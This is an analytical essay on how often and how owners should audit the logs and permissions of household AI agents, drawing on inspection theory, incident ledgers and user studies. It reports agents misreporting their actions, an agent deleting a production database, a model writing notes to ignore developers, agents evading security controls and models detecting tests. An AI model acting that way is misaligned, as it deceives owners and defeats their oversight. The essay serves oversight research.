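Suppose two customers' agents each move $5,000 into a savings account at another bank. One customer had asked for better interest, and the other's agent made the transfer unprompted. The two transfers look identical to the bank. The agents' providers also have the customers' instructions, but these are often ambiguous. For example, "Do something sensible with my spare cash" may or may not cover the transfer.

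The main reply to the case for provider duties is that no provider or regulator can know for certain whether an action was what a particular owner wanted. Yeh did not want to risk $200 on a table, but someone planning an anniversary dinner might have typed the same request and been delighted with the reservation. The "reasonable expectations" standard in Warner's draft lets the FTC judge what most people would have wanted. That is a sensible basis for a penalty, but it doesn't help either diner decide whether to keep the agent.

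A provider could guess better if it knew more about its customers, but it would have to collect more of their private information, which supporters of provider duties want to limit. Kolt discusses the less intrusive approach of training agents to be uncertain about their user's goals and to ask for clarification. That would have helped Yeh, but it also interrupts owners and returns the decision to them.

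The provider should be responsible for a faulty model, a missing log or a disconnection that doesn't work, because those faults don't depend on what any one customer wants. The provider could also ask every few months whether an old instruction still applies, such as one to share a calendar with a former partner, but only the owner can answer.

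## How often to check, and whether the date should be known in advance

Only the owner can say whether an old instruction still applies, but the answer is less useful the later it comes. If an agent has been sharing the owner's calendar with a former partner since June 1, a review on July 1 would end the unwanted sharing after one month, while a review the following May 1 would end it after eleven.

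Detection delay is the time between the start of a fault and its discovery. If a fault is equally likely to start on any day and lasts until the next review, the delay averages half the interval between reviews and can be as long as the whole interval. Suppose an agent rents a storage unit its owner doesn't need for $5 a day. An owner who reviews once a year will find it after about 182 days on average, when it has cost about $912. Monthly reviews reduce the average loss to $76, and weekly reviews reduce it to $17.50. If the agent rents the unit the day after a yearly review, the bill reaches about $1,820 before the next one.

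### The cheapest interval

Weekly reviews save money on storage units but use up a good deal of the owner's year. To find the interval with the lowest total cost, let c be the cost of one review, λ the number of new faults per day, h the daily loss from each fault and T the number of days between reviews. Reviews then cost c/T per day. Each fault lasts T/2 days on average and so costs hT/2, which makes the total

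cost per day = c/T + λhT/2.

A longer interval makes reviews cheaper and faults more expensive. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + λh/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c/λh).

Suppose a review takes $50 worth of the owner's time, four faults arise each year (λ = 4/365), and each fault costs the owner $5 a day until a review finds it. The cheapest interval between reviews is then √1,825, or about 43 days.

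| Interval | Average delay | Reviews, per year | Losses from faults, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 3.5 days | $2,607 | $70 | $2,677 |
| Monthly | 15 days | $600 | $304 | $904 |
| 43 days | 21.5 days | $424 | $430 | $854 |
| Quarterly | 46 days | $200 | $912 | $1,112 |
| Yearly | 182 days | $50 | $3,650 | $3,700 |

The owner doesn't need to find the exact best interval, because reviewing monthly costs only $50 a year more. Reviewing yearly costs more than four times as much as reviewing at the best interval.

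A yearly interval would be the cheapest if a $5-a-day fault arose only about once in 18 years. With four faults a year, it would be the cheapest only if each fault cost the owner no more than about seven cents a day, or if a single review cost $3,650. An owner with so little at stake could reasonably skip the audit.

At $20 an hour, $50 covers two and a half hours, about what the example household needs for the steps that can wait. The full five-hour review would cost $100 and raise the cheapest interval to about 60 days. Because the interval grows with the square root of the review's price, doubling the price lengthens the interval by only 41%.

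Even 60 days is probably too long, because reviewing more often leaves the total reading time over a year about the same. The owner reads each log entry once, whether the reviews are weekly or yearly. An extra review adds only the fixed work of signing in, exporting the record and remembering where things are. If that takes 15 minutes, c is $5 and the cheapest interval falls to about two weeks.

### When reviews miss things

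The formula rests on several assumptions, and the most generous is that a review finds every fault. Suppose instead that each review catches a given fault with probability q. The fault waits half an interval for its first review, and every miss adds a whole interval, so

average delay = T × (1/q − 1/2).

If the owner has a 50% chance of spotting the storage unit at each review, the average delay under yearly reviews is 18 months and the loss is about $2,740. The cheapest review interval drops from 43 days to about 25. An owner who skims thousands of entries may well have less than a 50% chance of spotting it.

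Owners notice some faults without any review, perhaps through a card statement or a puzzled friend. If an owner has the same chance of noticing a fault each day and would take 30 days on average, adding a yearly review shortens the average delay only to about 27.5 days. The review is mainly useful for faults that nobody would otherwise notice, such as an unused permission or a false entry in the agent's memory.

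The daily loss may also grow. A false memory can lead to one bad booking in its first month and several a week later in the year, as the agent bases further decisions on it. If the daily loss rises steadily from zero, the total loss grows with the square of the delay. Each fault would then cause 144 times as much loss under yearly reviews as under monthly ones, instead of 12 times as much.

### Irreversible actions and deadlines

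An irreversible action does all its damage at once. If it costs H and such actions happen λ times a day, the total is

cost per day = c/T + λH.

For this kind of harm, the interval affects only the effort spent on reviewing, not the size of the loss. If this were the only kind of harm, the owner would do best never to review and to spend the time on checks before the agent acts. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* describes an extreme case, in which a coding agent called Cursor deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a firm that makes car rental software, too quickly for an engineer checking its work once a minute to stop it.

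A review can still prevent an agent from repeating an error. If an agent has the wrong address for the accountant and sends one tax document a month, it will misdirect about six on average before a yearly review, but no more than one before a monthly review.

Many household mistakes are reversible for a while and then stop being so. If an owner has D days to cancel something, and reviews come every T days, the chance that a review falls within the window is

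D/T, when D is shorter than T.

A yearly review falls within a 14-day cancellation period in less than 4% of cases, a monthly review in 46%, and a fortnightly review in all of them. With a 60-day deadline, a yearly review is in time in only 16% of cases. The interval between reviews should therefore be no longer than the shortest deadline the owner cares about, which is a matter of weeks for most purchases.

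### How long agents' faults have lasted

There are no good figures on how long faults in household agents go unnoticed. The closest figures come from two security companies that sell to organisations worried about this problem.

The 70-day median that Vogel cites comes from Manifold's Agent Incident Ledger. Salivio (2026), in *Manifold launches ledger of AI agent security incidents*, says it measures the time from the agent's first unauthorised action to public disclosure. The people running the agent often knew sooner, with a median of 20 days between their discovery of a problem and its disclosure. Subtracting 20 from 70 suggests that discovery took about 50 days, but this is only a rough guess, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. A review every 100 days that caught every problem would also have an average delay of 50 days.

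A long delay before an incident becomes public is also poor evidence that it was detected late. Incidents that a security control caught took a median of 111 days to become public, compared with 50 days for the rest. A company that catches its own agent during a test can presumably take its time reporting it, while a website owner who finds an agent in their system has no reason to wait.

Of the 59 incidents in the ledger, 18 were found in a later review, 16 only after someone saw the damage, 11 by a security control and eight through an outside report. The other six have no stated method. Later review therefore found more incidents than security controls did. But the ledger lists only cases in which an agent deleted, leaked, published or accessed something without authorisation. It leaves out actions that a control blocked, such as sending an email, so these counts make monitoring look less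 effective than it is.

At least 29 of the incidents happened during tests or training, and most involved OpenAI or Anthropic, which publish detailed reports on themselves. Instinct appears once and Meta five times. The ledger goes back only to July 2025, so it can't yet include a fault that began this autumn and will take a year to surface. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* similarly warns that its own list, which relies mostly on public reports, may be missing much more severe incidents that companies never reported or never caught.

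The other company, Trellix, surveyed 600 chief information security officers at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they put the time to detect an insider incident at about seven hours and the time to respond at another eight. Only the seven hours are detection delay, though people sometimes combine the two into a 15-hour figure.

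To match seven hours, an owner would have to hold a perfect review every 14 hours. But the survey is weak evidence that anyone achieves seven hours with AI agents, because it asked about all insider incidents, and AI or other autonomous systems caused only 28% of them on average. Employees and other trusted users caused the rest, by accident or on purpose. The officers were also estimating, and could only count incidents they had found. In the same survey, 63% said they couldn't see well enough how employees use AI tools, and 79% said AI made insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate.

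Discovery times of hours and of weeks may both be accurate, since a large company's security team will quickly notice some problems that set off an alarm and take months to find those that don't. A household has no such team, so it should expect the longer delay unless it has a good monitor.

### A year of undiscovered fraud

Workplace fraud is a much older example of people misusing access that someone else gave them. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects cases from its members every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. A typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, according to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026). The figure was the same in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), which drew on 1,921 cases.

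About half of the frauds lasted a year or more, long enough to survive at least one annual check if the organisation held one. If yearly reviews caught every fraud, none would last longer than 12 months and the typical one would last six. Discovery also came too late for most victims to get their money back. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that 56% recovered nothing, 29% part of the loss and 15% all of it.

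Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. The household equivalent is a message from someone the agent has dealt with, such as a friend asking why they received a strange invitation. An owner who tells regular contacts about the agent and gives them a way to complain without going through it may discover problems sooner than one who adds an extra review.

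ACFE also finds that organisations with anti-fraud controls have lower losses and detect fraud sooner. The controls may not be the cause, because well-run organisations may have both more controls and less fraud. The comparison with agents is also loose because embezzlers hide their thefts, whereas Yeh's agent made its reservation openly. An honest mistake should be easier to find, although households don't have paid staff to check for one.

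### Fixed dates for learning and random checks for incentives

An embezzler who knows the auditor comes every January can put the money back in December. So surprise matters when someone would behave differently if they knew the date.

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) analyses this choice for a regulator and a firm. The firm sells a product whose quality is either high or low. Quality changes partly by chance, but the firm's effort makes an improvement more likely and a decline less likely. Effort costs money, and outsiders can't observe it. The firm's earnings depend on its reputation, which is the public's estimate of the product's current quality. The regulator can pay for an inspection that reveals the true quality to everyone. It commits in advance to a rule for when to inspect, and chooses the rule that serves it best while keeping the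 firm at full effort.

If the regulator mainly wants information, a second inspection the day after the first would be a waste, because the regulator already knows the quality. That knowledge gradually goes out of date, and eventually another inspection becomes worthwhile. A fixed date puts the inspection at that point, whereas a random one may come when there is little to learn.

If the regulator mainly wants to keep the firm working, a fixed date has a weakness, because the firm has little reason to try just after an inspection and a strong reason just before the next. Varas and colleagues show that the best rule in this case is to inspect at random with a constant hazard rate, so that the chance of an inspection next week is the same whether the last one was yesterday or a year ago.

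A small calculation shows how much surprise can save. Effort today pays off only if it still affects quality when the inspector arrives. Let its value fall to e^(−τ) of the full amount when the next inspection is τ years away, and suppose the firm works only if it expects at least half the full value. With fixed inspections T years apart, the hardest moment is just after one of them, so the regulator needs

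e^(−T) ≥ 1/2, or T ≤ 0.69 years.

With random inspections M years apart on average, the expected value is the same every day:

1/(1 + M) ≥ 1/2, or M ≤ 1 year.

Random inspections once a year on average therefore keep the firm working as reliably as fixed ones about every eight months, so the regulator needs nearly a third fewer inspections. The exact reduction depends on the numbers in this example, which are invented.

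The main theorem covers a regulator that wants both information and effort. After each inspection, the firm gets a "holiday", a fixed period without inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects a fraction of the firms immediately, and each of the others faces the same constant chance of inspection from then on. This rule includes fixed dates as a special case, when every firm is inspected at the end of its holiday, and purely random checks as another, when the holiday shrinks to nothing.

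Varas and colleagues give restaurant hygiene inspections as a typical example of random checks and aircraft maintenance as a typical example of scheduled ones. The US Federal Aviation Administration schedules some maintenance checks by flight hours instead of by date, with one kind due every 400 to 600 hours. An owner could similarly review an agent after a certain number of actions. If the example household's agent took ten times as many actions and produced ten times as many faults, the cheapest review interval would shrink from 43 days to about 14.

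### What surprise costs

Accidental faults last longer on average when reviews happen at random than when they are equally frequent but evenly spaced. Suppose an owner rolls a die every Sunday and reviews the agent on a six. The reviews will be six weeks apart on average, but a fault will last about 38.5 days on average, compared with 21 days if the owner reviewed every sixth Sunday. This is because random gaps vary in length and a fault is more likely to start during a long one. If a fault costs $5 a day, using the die adds almost $90 to its average cost.

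Picking one random day in each six-week block is a way to keep some surprise with less added delay. The average delay is then about 24.5 days, only 3.5 days longer than with fixed dates. Anyone trying to anticipate the review would know it was coming within the block but not on which day. Once it had happened, they would be safe for the rest of the block, much as a firm is during its holiday.

Random checks also have to be frequent enough to worry someone. Varas and colleagues cite earlier work by the economist Edward Lazear, who concluded that monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly and random otherwise. If an owner is willing to spend only one afternoon a year on the agent and picks the date at random, the chance of a check on any given day is just 1 in 365. Announcing the date at least focuses everyone's attention on that day.

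### Preventing breakdowns

The kind of work also matters. In a related theory of inspections, an employer hires someone for a project that ends publicly in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. Working brings a breakthrough closer, and shirking risks a breakdown. An inspection reveals whether the worker has ever shirked, and if so, the employer ends the project. The employer looks for the cheapest inspection schedule that keeps the worker working.

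Evenly spaced inspections are cheapest when work mainly speeds up breakthroughs, as at a start-up. If the work mainly prevents breakdowns, as when a bank manages its risks, it is cheapest to inspect at random, with the chance of an inspection staying the same however long ago the last one was.

This is because shirkers differ in how far ahead they look. Someone who neglects a machine expects it to fail before long and end the job, so they worry about inspections that might come soon and hardly at all about one eight months away. With random timing, an inspection could come tomorrow. An inventor who idles delays the breakthrough that would end the project, so they expect to still be there for a distant inspection and have reason to fear it.

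Much of a personal agent's work resembles maintenance, in that nothing notable happens as long as it keeps paying the bills and doesn't give away secrets. The theory therefore favours random checks on bills and messages, if someone would slack off without them. Selling a car is more like working towards a breakthrough, so checking progress on a fixed date would be better, such as the first of each month.

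These results assume that an inspection always finds past shirking. In a more realistic version, shirking leaves evidence only some of the time. If evidence appears at a rate δ while the worker shirks, someone who has shirked for t days passes an inspection with probability

e^(−δt).

If evidence of shirking appears once every 100 days on average, a worker who has shirked for 43 days still has a 65% chance of passing an inspection. After a full year, the chance is below 3%. An inspector who finds nothing today is unlikely to find anything tomorrow, because new evidence has had little time to appear. Inspections that can miss shirking should therefore be further apart than perfect ones.

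This makes fixed dates more attractive. They remain the best choice for work aimed at breakthroughs, and they become the best choice for maintenance unless good work greatly reduces the rate of breakdowns. If it does, the best schedule begins with a period of no inspections after each inspection, followed by some chance of an inspection when that period ends and a constant chance from then on. Varas and colleagues find nearly the same pattern for a different reason, since their regulator waits until its knowledge is out of date, while the regulator in this model waits for evidence to build up.

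The quiet period matters less for an owner than it might seem, because most of a household agent's faults leave evidence immediately, such as a payment or a sent email. The owner misses them because the record is long, and waiting to check makes it longer.

### Who gains by passing

All of this theory is about inspecting someone who gains by passing and can change their behaviour to do so. Yeh's agent gained nothing from booking a table and would presumably have made the same mistake the day before a review as the day after. With accidental faults like this one, the owner is only trying to learn what went wrong, and fixed dates are better because the owner finds such faults sooner with the same number of reviews.

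There is some evidence that agents misreport what they have done. Salivio reports that Manifold counts deception in nine of its 59 incidents. In one, Meta's Muse had synchronised a columnist's messages but said that it saw only notifications. In another, an agent from the software company Replit told a user that a rollback was impossible. The ledger also lists separately three incidents in which agents left instructions for themselves. In one, an unreleased OpenAI model in training wrote notes into its own summaries telling itself to ignore the developer's messages later on. None of these cases shows an agent behaving well before a known review date and badly afterwards.

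The theory fits the provider much better. The provider earns money when an owner renews, and if the owner's permissions lapse on a known date, it knows when it needs to make a good impression. In the month before that date, it could have the agent ask for approval more often, stop steering the owner towards its own products and send a cheerful summary of money saved. It could also delay a price rise until the day after. Varas and colleagues call this window dressing. No provider appears to have been caught doing it, though an individual owner would have trouble noticing.

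Spreading the review dates across the year helps a little. If a million customers each renew on the anniversary of signing up, about 2,740 reach their date each day. The provider can't release a more careful model just for those customers, but it can change the settings on their accounts. It is harder for the provider to prepare for a check if it doesn't know the date.

An owner's review also gives the provider a weaker incentive than the regulator's inspection gives the firm. In the model by Varas and colleagues, inspection results are public, so a bad one damages the firm's whole reputation. An owner who finds a fault usually tells nobody, and the provider loses one customer at most. If owners or an independent tester published what they found, a random check on a few accounts could influence how the provider treats every account.

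The regulator also commits to its rule, which is harder for a household. An owner who rolls a die to decide whether to check the agent may roll again if the check would fall on a sunny Sunday. An owner who puts a surprise check in a calendar the agent manages also reveals the date to the agent. A paper reminder would avoid this.

### Models that notice tests

Random timing doesn't help if a model can detect a test from its content, and advanced models sometimes output text during a test that identifies it as a likely test.

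Suppose a new version of an agent misbehaves less often in tests than the old version, but more often mentions that it is being tested. The new version may be safer, better at recognising tests, or both. A tester could compare how often the two versions misbehave in runs where they don't mention a test, but an agent can suspect a test without mentioning it.

The problem matters most to owners when they stage a test, such as sending a message about an invented appointment to see whether a disconnected agent can still read it. A name like Dr Quillfeather is easy to search for but looks made up. An ordinary name with an unusual time, such as Dr Harris at 10:40, would be harder to recognise as a test and nearly as easy to trace.

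Reading the log of real work avoids much of the problem, because the agent did that work without any sign of a staged test. The agent may still know that its owner reads the log, but it can't tell which entries the owner will read closely. An owner can therefore renew permissions on a fixed yearly date and check payments and messages on random days. The provider has to know the renewal date so that it can ask in time.

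## What an owner can find in a year of records

An owner who checks an agent on random days is reading a sample of its log, and a fault outside the sample stays hidden. The example household's log holds 18,250 records for the year, of which 10 are harmful. Suppose the owner picks 200 records at random and spends 30 seconds on each, or an hour and 40 minutes in all. If N is the number of records, K the number of harmful ones and n the number the owner reads, the chance of meeting at least one harmful record is very nearly

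1 − (1 − n/N)^K.

Each of the ten harmful records has a 1.1% chance of being in the sample, so the owner has only about a 10% chance of seeing any of them. Raising that chance to 95% would mean reading about 4,700 records, which would take 39 hours.

After those 39 hours, the owner would have read only about a quarter of the log and seen, on average, between two and three of the ten harmful records. Finding all ten would mean reading nearly the whole log, which would take about 152 hours.

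The owner also has to recognise a harmful record on seeing it. If that happens with probability q, the chance of finding at least one becomes

1 − (1 − qn/N)^K.

If an owner recognises half of the harmful records (q = 0.5), the 10% chance falls to about 5%, and reaching a 95% chance takes 79 hours of reading.

A clean sample also gives the owner little assurance. By the 3/n rule used earlier for earned autonomy, 200 harmless records give 95% confidence that fewer than 1.5% of the agent's actions are harmful. The agent could still have taken about 270 harmful actions in the year, or about 550 if the owner recognises only half of them.

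Random reading works much better for common faults than for rare ones. If the agent mishandles one record in 50, perhaps by filing a message in the wrong place about once a day, a random sample of 200 records has a 98% chance of including at least one example. In an hour or two of random reading, an owner can learn that an agent is generally careless, but will probably miss a serious fault that happened only once.

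### Choosing which records to read

The owner can do far better by filtering the log first. Suppose 900 of the year's records involve money, a deletion or a new recipient, and these include 9 of the 10 harmful records. (The household's payments, contracts and messages to new people total 282, which leaves about 600 deletions, or fewer than two a day.) Reading all 900 takes 7.5 hours, and one in 100 is harmful, compared with one in 1,825 in the full log.

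An owner who has only an hour and 40 minutes should spend it on this pile too.

| 200 records chosen at random from | Chance of meeting a harmful record | Chance of recognising one, if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole log | 10% | 5% |
| The 900 filtered records | 90% | 65% |

The tenth harmful record might be the medical detail that the agent sent to the owner's brother instead of the owner's wife. The filter misses it because it involved no money or deletion and the brother is an old contact. A random search of the other 17,350 records would be very unlikely to find it, so the owner is more likely to hear about it from the brother.

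This assumes that nine of the ten would fall inside the filter. Nobody seems to have published figures on which kinds of action cause most of the harm in households, and filtering by money would help an owner much less if the agent's main harm is giving away secrets to friends.

### How often people recognise an error

Experiments suggest that recognising half of the harmful records is about right for people who know they are looking for errors and have several minutes for each item. But these experiments were single sessions, mostly on tasks the researchers had chosen, and there appears to be no study of owners reviewing a year of their own agents' work.

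*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and shows its plan, its steps and screenshots of its actions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, who each took part for an hour.

Participants in the first study ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent had strayed from the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

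The second study was closer to a yearly review, because participants imagined that they were coming back to finished work and had to judge whether the answer was right. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to difficulty. The explanations people gave for their misses are more informative, because they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A log is mostly a list of reasonable-looking steps, and reserving a table looks like one of them unless the reader remembers that Yeh had only asked about a table.

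For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions, linking each item to the matching part of the record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, four with the old display and four with the new one. Accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one, which is not a meaningful difference in a study this small. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole gain came from no longer rejecting correct answers.

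When people caught an error, they did so faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But the display also raised their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. One possible reason is that the display relied on the agent's own account of what it had done, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met got a green check mark. A provider that turns a year's log into an attractive report could easily give its customers the same false confidence.

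Errors in code can be judged more strictly than answers about aquarium tickets. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks, code that visibly failed the checks supplied with the task for another two, and code with a silent flaw for the last two. The silently flawed code passed the checks but broke one of the stated requirements.

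Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent flaws with a usable result. They handed in the other 43 flawed solutions and rated their confidence at four or five out of five for 34 of them.

Laziness doesn't explain this, since participants did some checking beyond what the task required in 65 of the 71 cases. But much of that checking could not have exposed the flaw. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example would never reveal that, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the flaw in 35 cases, but in five of those they looked at it and still missed what it meant.

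An owner can make the same mistake. They might open the record of a dinner reservation, confirm that the restaurant exists and the date is right, and move on without comparing the booking with the original request. It helps to decide beforehand what would count as an error.

Knowing the subject also seems to help. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent flaws, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results are mildly encouraging for owners checking work that involves their own friends and plans, which they know better than anyone, but less so for tasks they delegated because they found them difficult, such as comparing insurance policies.

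The 50% figure from these experiments is probably too high for a household, for two reasons. Errors were common in the experiments, whereas only one record in 100 is harmful even in the filtered pile, and a reader who has just read 80 harmless entries is unlikely to look hard at the next. People also took much longer than 30 seconds. Judgments in the third Magentic-UI study took nearly four minutes on average, and programmers who fixed a silent flaw spent 10.8 minutes on the task, against 5.8 for those who didn't. At four minutes each, the 900 filtered records would take 60 hours instead of 7.5. On the other hand, a single payment is easier to judge than a web search with a dozen steps, and owners have their own money at stake.

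### What owners remember and what they notice

Many owners would skip most of the log and start from what they remember going wrong. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) give a good reason not to rely on memory. They analysed 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, found 4,367 that described an agent handling a delegated task in a way its user didn't expect, and sorted the failures into 23 kinds. Most of the posts came from communities interested in coding. They then surveyed 73 experienced users.

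When asked to describe a time an agent had let them down, only 36 of the 73 people described a specific failure, and their answers together covered 14 of the 23 kinds. The researchers then gave each person five short scenarios to read, and at least one person had experienced each of the 23 kinds. For example, nobody had mentioned an agent being too flattering or apologetic before reading the scenarios, but 13 of the 16 people who read about it had experienced it.

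A yearly review should therefore include a list of specific questions. "Did it do anything important without asking?" and "Did it ever say it had done something it hadn't?" are better than "Any problems this year?" and add no extra work. The second question matters because false reports of completed actions made up about 10% of the failures described on Reddit, and an owner who reads only the agent's summary can't catch them.

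Mittal and colleagues also found that the failures people rated as most serious, such as an agent getting round a security control, tended to be those they expected to be hardest to notice. These were opinions, and nobody tested whether participants could notice the failures. If the participants are right, an average recognition rate overstates how often people notice the most serious failures.

Suppose that three of the nine harmful records in the filtered pile are serious and the owner recognises each with a probability of 20%, while the other six are minor and the probability is 65%. The average is still 50%, and an owner who reads all 900 records still finds four or five faults. But the chance of missing all three serious ones is

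0.8³ ≈ 51%.

The owner would come away with a respectable list of small mistakes and, about half the time, no idea that anything serious had happened.

The most common longer-term remedy for a failure was changing the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the remedies from people who had experienced the failure. People who only imagined it were more likely to suggest changing permissions. That is usually the more reliable fix, as Yue's lost instruction showed.

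Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than those who hadn't, and they were more willing to delegate again. They may have found a fix that worked, or they may simply have got used to the failure. One participant, who had to discard an agent's changes and redo the work by hand, began inspecting every change but called the failure "slightly serious". An owner reviewing the year's records could easily accept something that would have alarmed them at the start of the year.

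### Approval fatigue and lost skill

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using agents makes people worse at judging them: "oversight degrades the overseer". The discussion so far has left out this effect by treating the owner's ability to judge as fixed.

The argument is that an agent produces far more steps than its user can follow and keeps stopping to ask for permission, so the user develops approval fatigue and begins to approve without reading. The user also gets less practice at the work itself and gradually loses the skill needed to tell good work from bad. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

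Mitchell and colleagues add that if companies treat approval as a sign of good work and use it in training, agents may learn to produce whatever a tired person approves, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Training would then reinforce the conditions that made people careless.

Some of these claims are better supported than others. Many reports describe approval fatigue, including some from companies that make agents. The evidence on lost thinking skills is newer, and the paper describes one prominent result, on the brain activity of people who write essays with a language model, as initial. The paper describes the training loop as a possibility but doesn't show that it has happened.

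One objection to the paper is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone is expected to authorise. In Dissanayake's experiment, frequent users of agents were no better than others at catching silent flaws, which suggests that exposure alone doesn't teach people to check. But after participants saw halfway through how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent flaws they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Some of that may have been practice at the tasks, but people do seem to improve when they find out what they missed.

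A yearly review largely avoids approval fatigue because it doesn't interrupt the owner. It also resembles two remedies that Mitchell and colleagues recommend, reviewing related actions as a batch and re-examining past decisions in an audit. But the fatigue can return if the owner reviews 900 records in one sitting, because clicking through a long list of finished actions is much like clicking through prompts. Spreading the review over four evenings, two hours at a time, would be better than spending a whole Saturday on it.

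With a yearly review, an owner probably loses more skill than with frequent checks. An owner who approves every hotel booking knows roughly what hotels cost. After eleven months of leaving bookings to the agent, the same owner may not know whether $180 is a good price or remember why the trip in March had to be on a Tuesday.

The owner also gets almost no practice at reviewing. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 silent flaws when the flaw came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so chance could explain much of the gap. Still, if one correct result is enough to make people relax, what an owner learns in one yearly review won't keep them alert until the next.

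An owner needs no training to tell whether they wanted an email to go to their sister, but checking tax forms and contract terms takes more skill. For these, the paper's remedy is to do the underlying work without AI from time to time. An owner might book one trip or compare one insurance renewal by hand each year, which takes an evening and gives them something to judge the agent's work against.

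Owners can also measure how well they are reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, and seeing whether the reviewer catches them. In a household, a partner could add ten invented harmful entries to a copy of the log. If the owner spots four, the recognition rate is about 40%. If the owner also finds three real faults in the same reading, the number of real faults in those records is probably nearer to

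3 / 0.4 = 7.5.

This estimate is rough because four out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, and invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones. It could still keep an owner who has found three faults from assuming there were only three. An owner who misses a canary could also reasonably stop for the evening.

### Whether people look at their permissions

Reviewing permissions takes much less reading than auditing the log, but people rarely do it. For *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2021), Balash, Wu and colleagues used a browser extension to read the list of apps linked to the accounts of 214 Google users. Of these users, 143 had given at least one outside app access to data in their account, beyond signing in with Google. Eighty per cent of the 143 said they rarely or never reviewed that access.

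Checking the account was more reliable than relying on memory. In an earlier survey, 95 of the 214 participants said they had never given an outside app access to their account or weren't sure, but 52 of them had. Apps had held their access for 285 days on average, and the oldest permission dated back nearly seven years. Some participants were surprised that an app they had deleted from their phone could still reach their account.

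Each participant explored the list for one minute and then went through it app by app. Of those with apps, 43% wanted to remove at least one. This took only a few minutes, whereas reading log records at random for an hour and 40 minutes has a 10% chance of finding a harmful one. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since an unwanted permission may never do any harm. But an owner can recognise an unwanted permission at once, without reconstructing what anybody did with it.

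The odds that a participant wanted to keep an app were about six times as high if they had used it in the past month. Google's page didn't show when an app was last used, and some participants asked for that. Since an always-on agent always looks recently used, its list should show when it last used each permission, not just when it last ran.

When Balash and colleagues asked people how often they would like to reapprove their apps if Google required it, 59% chose once a year and 29% once a month. This is the closest thing to public support for yearly renewal in any of these studies, but it is a stated preference from people who had just come across apps they had forgotten. About half of all participants said they would change their settings, but the researchers did not check whether they did. If four in five people don't look at a page that has always been available, a reminder may do little,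 which is another argument for letting permissions lapse.

People who do look may still choose badly. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues recruited 205 Americans to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about which personal data the assistant could share with tools such as a travel booking service or a bank. In a quarter of the questions, the assistant asked for data the tool didn't need.

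No participant made an appropriate choice every time, and only 19% did so for at least nine requests in ten. Sharing too much was far more common than sharing too little. Participants shared data 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought a tool needed it, and still shared it 38% of the time when they correctly saw that the tool didn't.

The researchers judged each choice by whether the tool needed the data to do its job, which is a debatable standard. Under it, withholding a passport number from a booking tool is a mistake, even if the person simply prefers to type it in themselves. Participants were guarded with sensitive data, and withheld their Social Security number 46% of the time when a tool needed it. They were least careful with data that sounded harmless and obscure. For example, they shared the name of their online workspace unnecessarily in 89% of cases.

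An owner renewing 20 permissions will probably think hard about access to the bank account and approve those with dull technical names without much thought. A provider could help by listing beside each permission how the agent used it that year, such as "read your work calendar 212 times to plan your commute".

### Letting AI do the reading

Wu and colleagues then built a model that predicts each person's choices from that person's earlier decisions and those of similar people. It was right 85% of the time. At that rate, an assistant filling in the owner's 20 renewals would get about three wrong. The model was right 67% of the time for people whose earlier decisions it hadn't seen, and a history of one to four queries raised its accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

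A more accurate model would not solve the problem, because it learns from what people choose, and people share too much. It would be more useful for pointing out surprises, such as a permission the owner has just renewed but would normally refuse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own decision before they see the AI's, because seeing a suggestion first tends to sway the decision towards it. An owner could mark all 20 permissions alone, then compare the list with the model's and reconsider only the permissions where the two differ.

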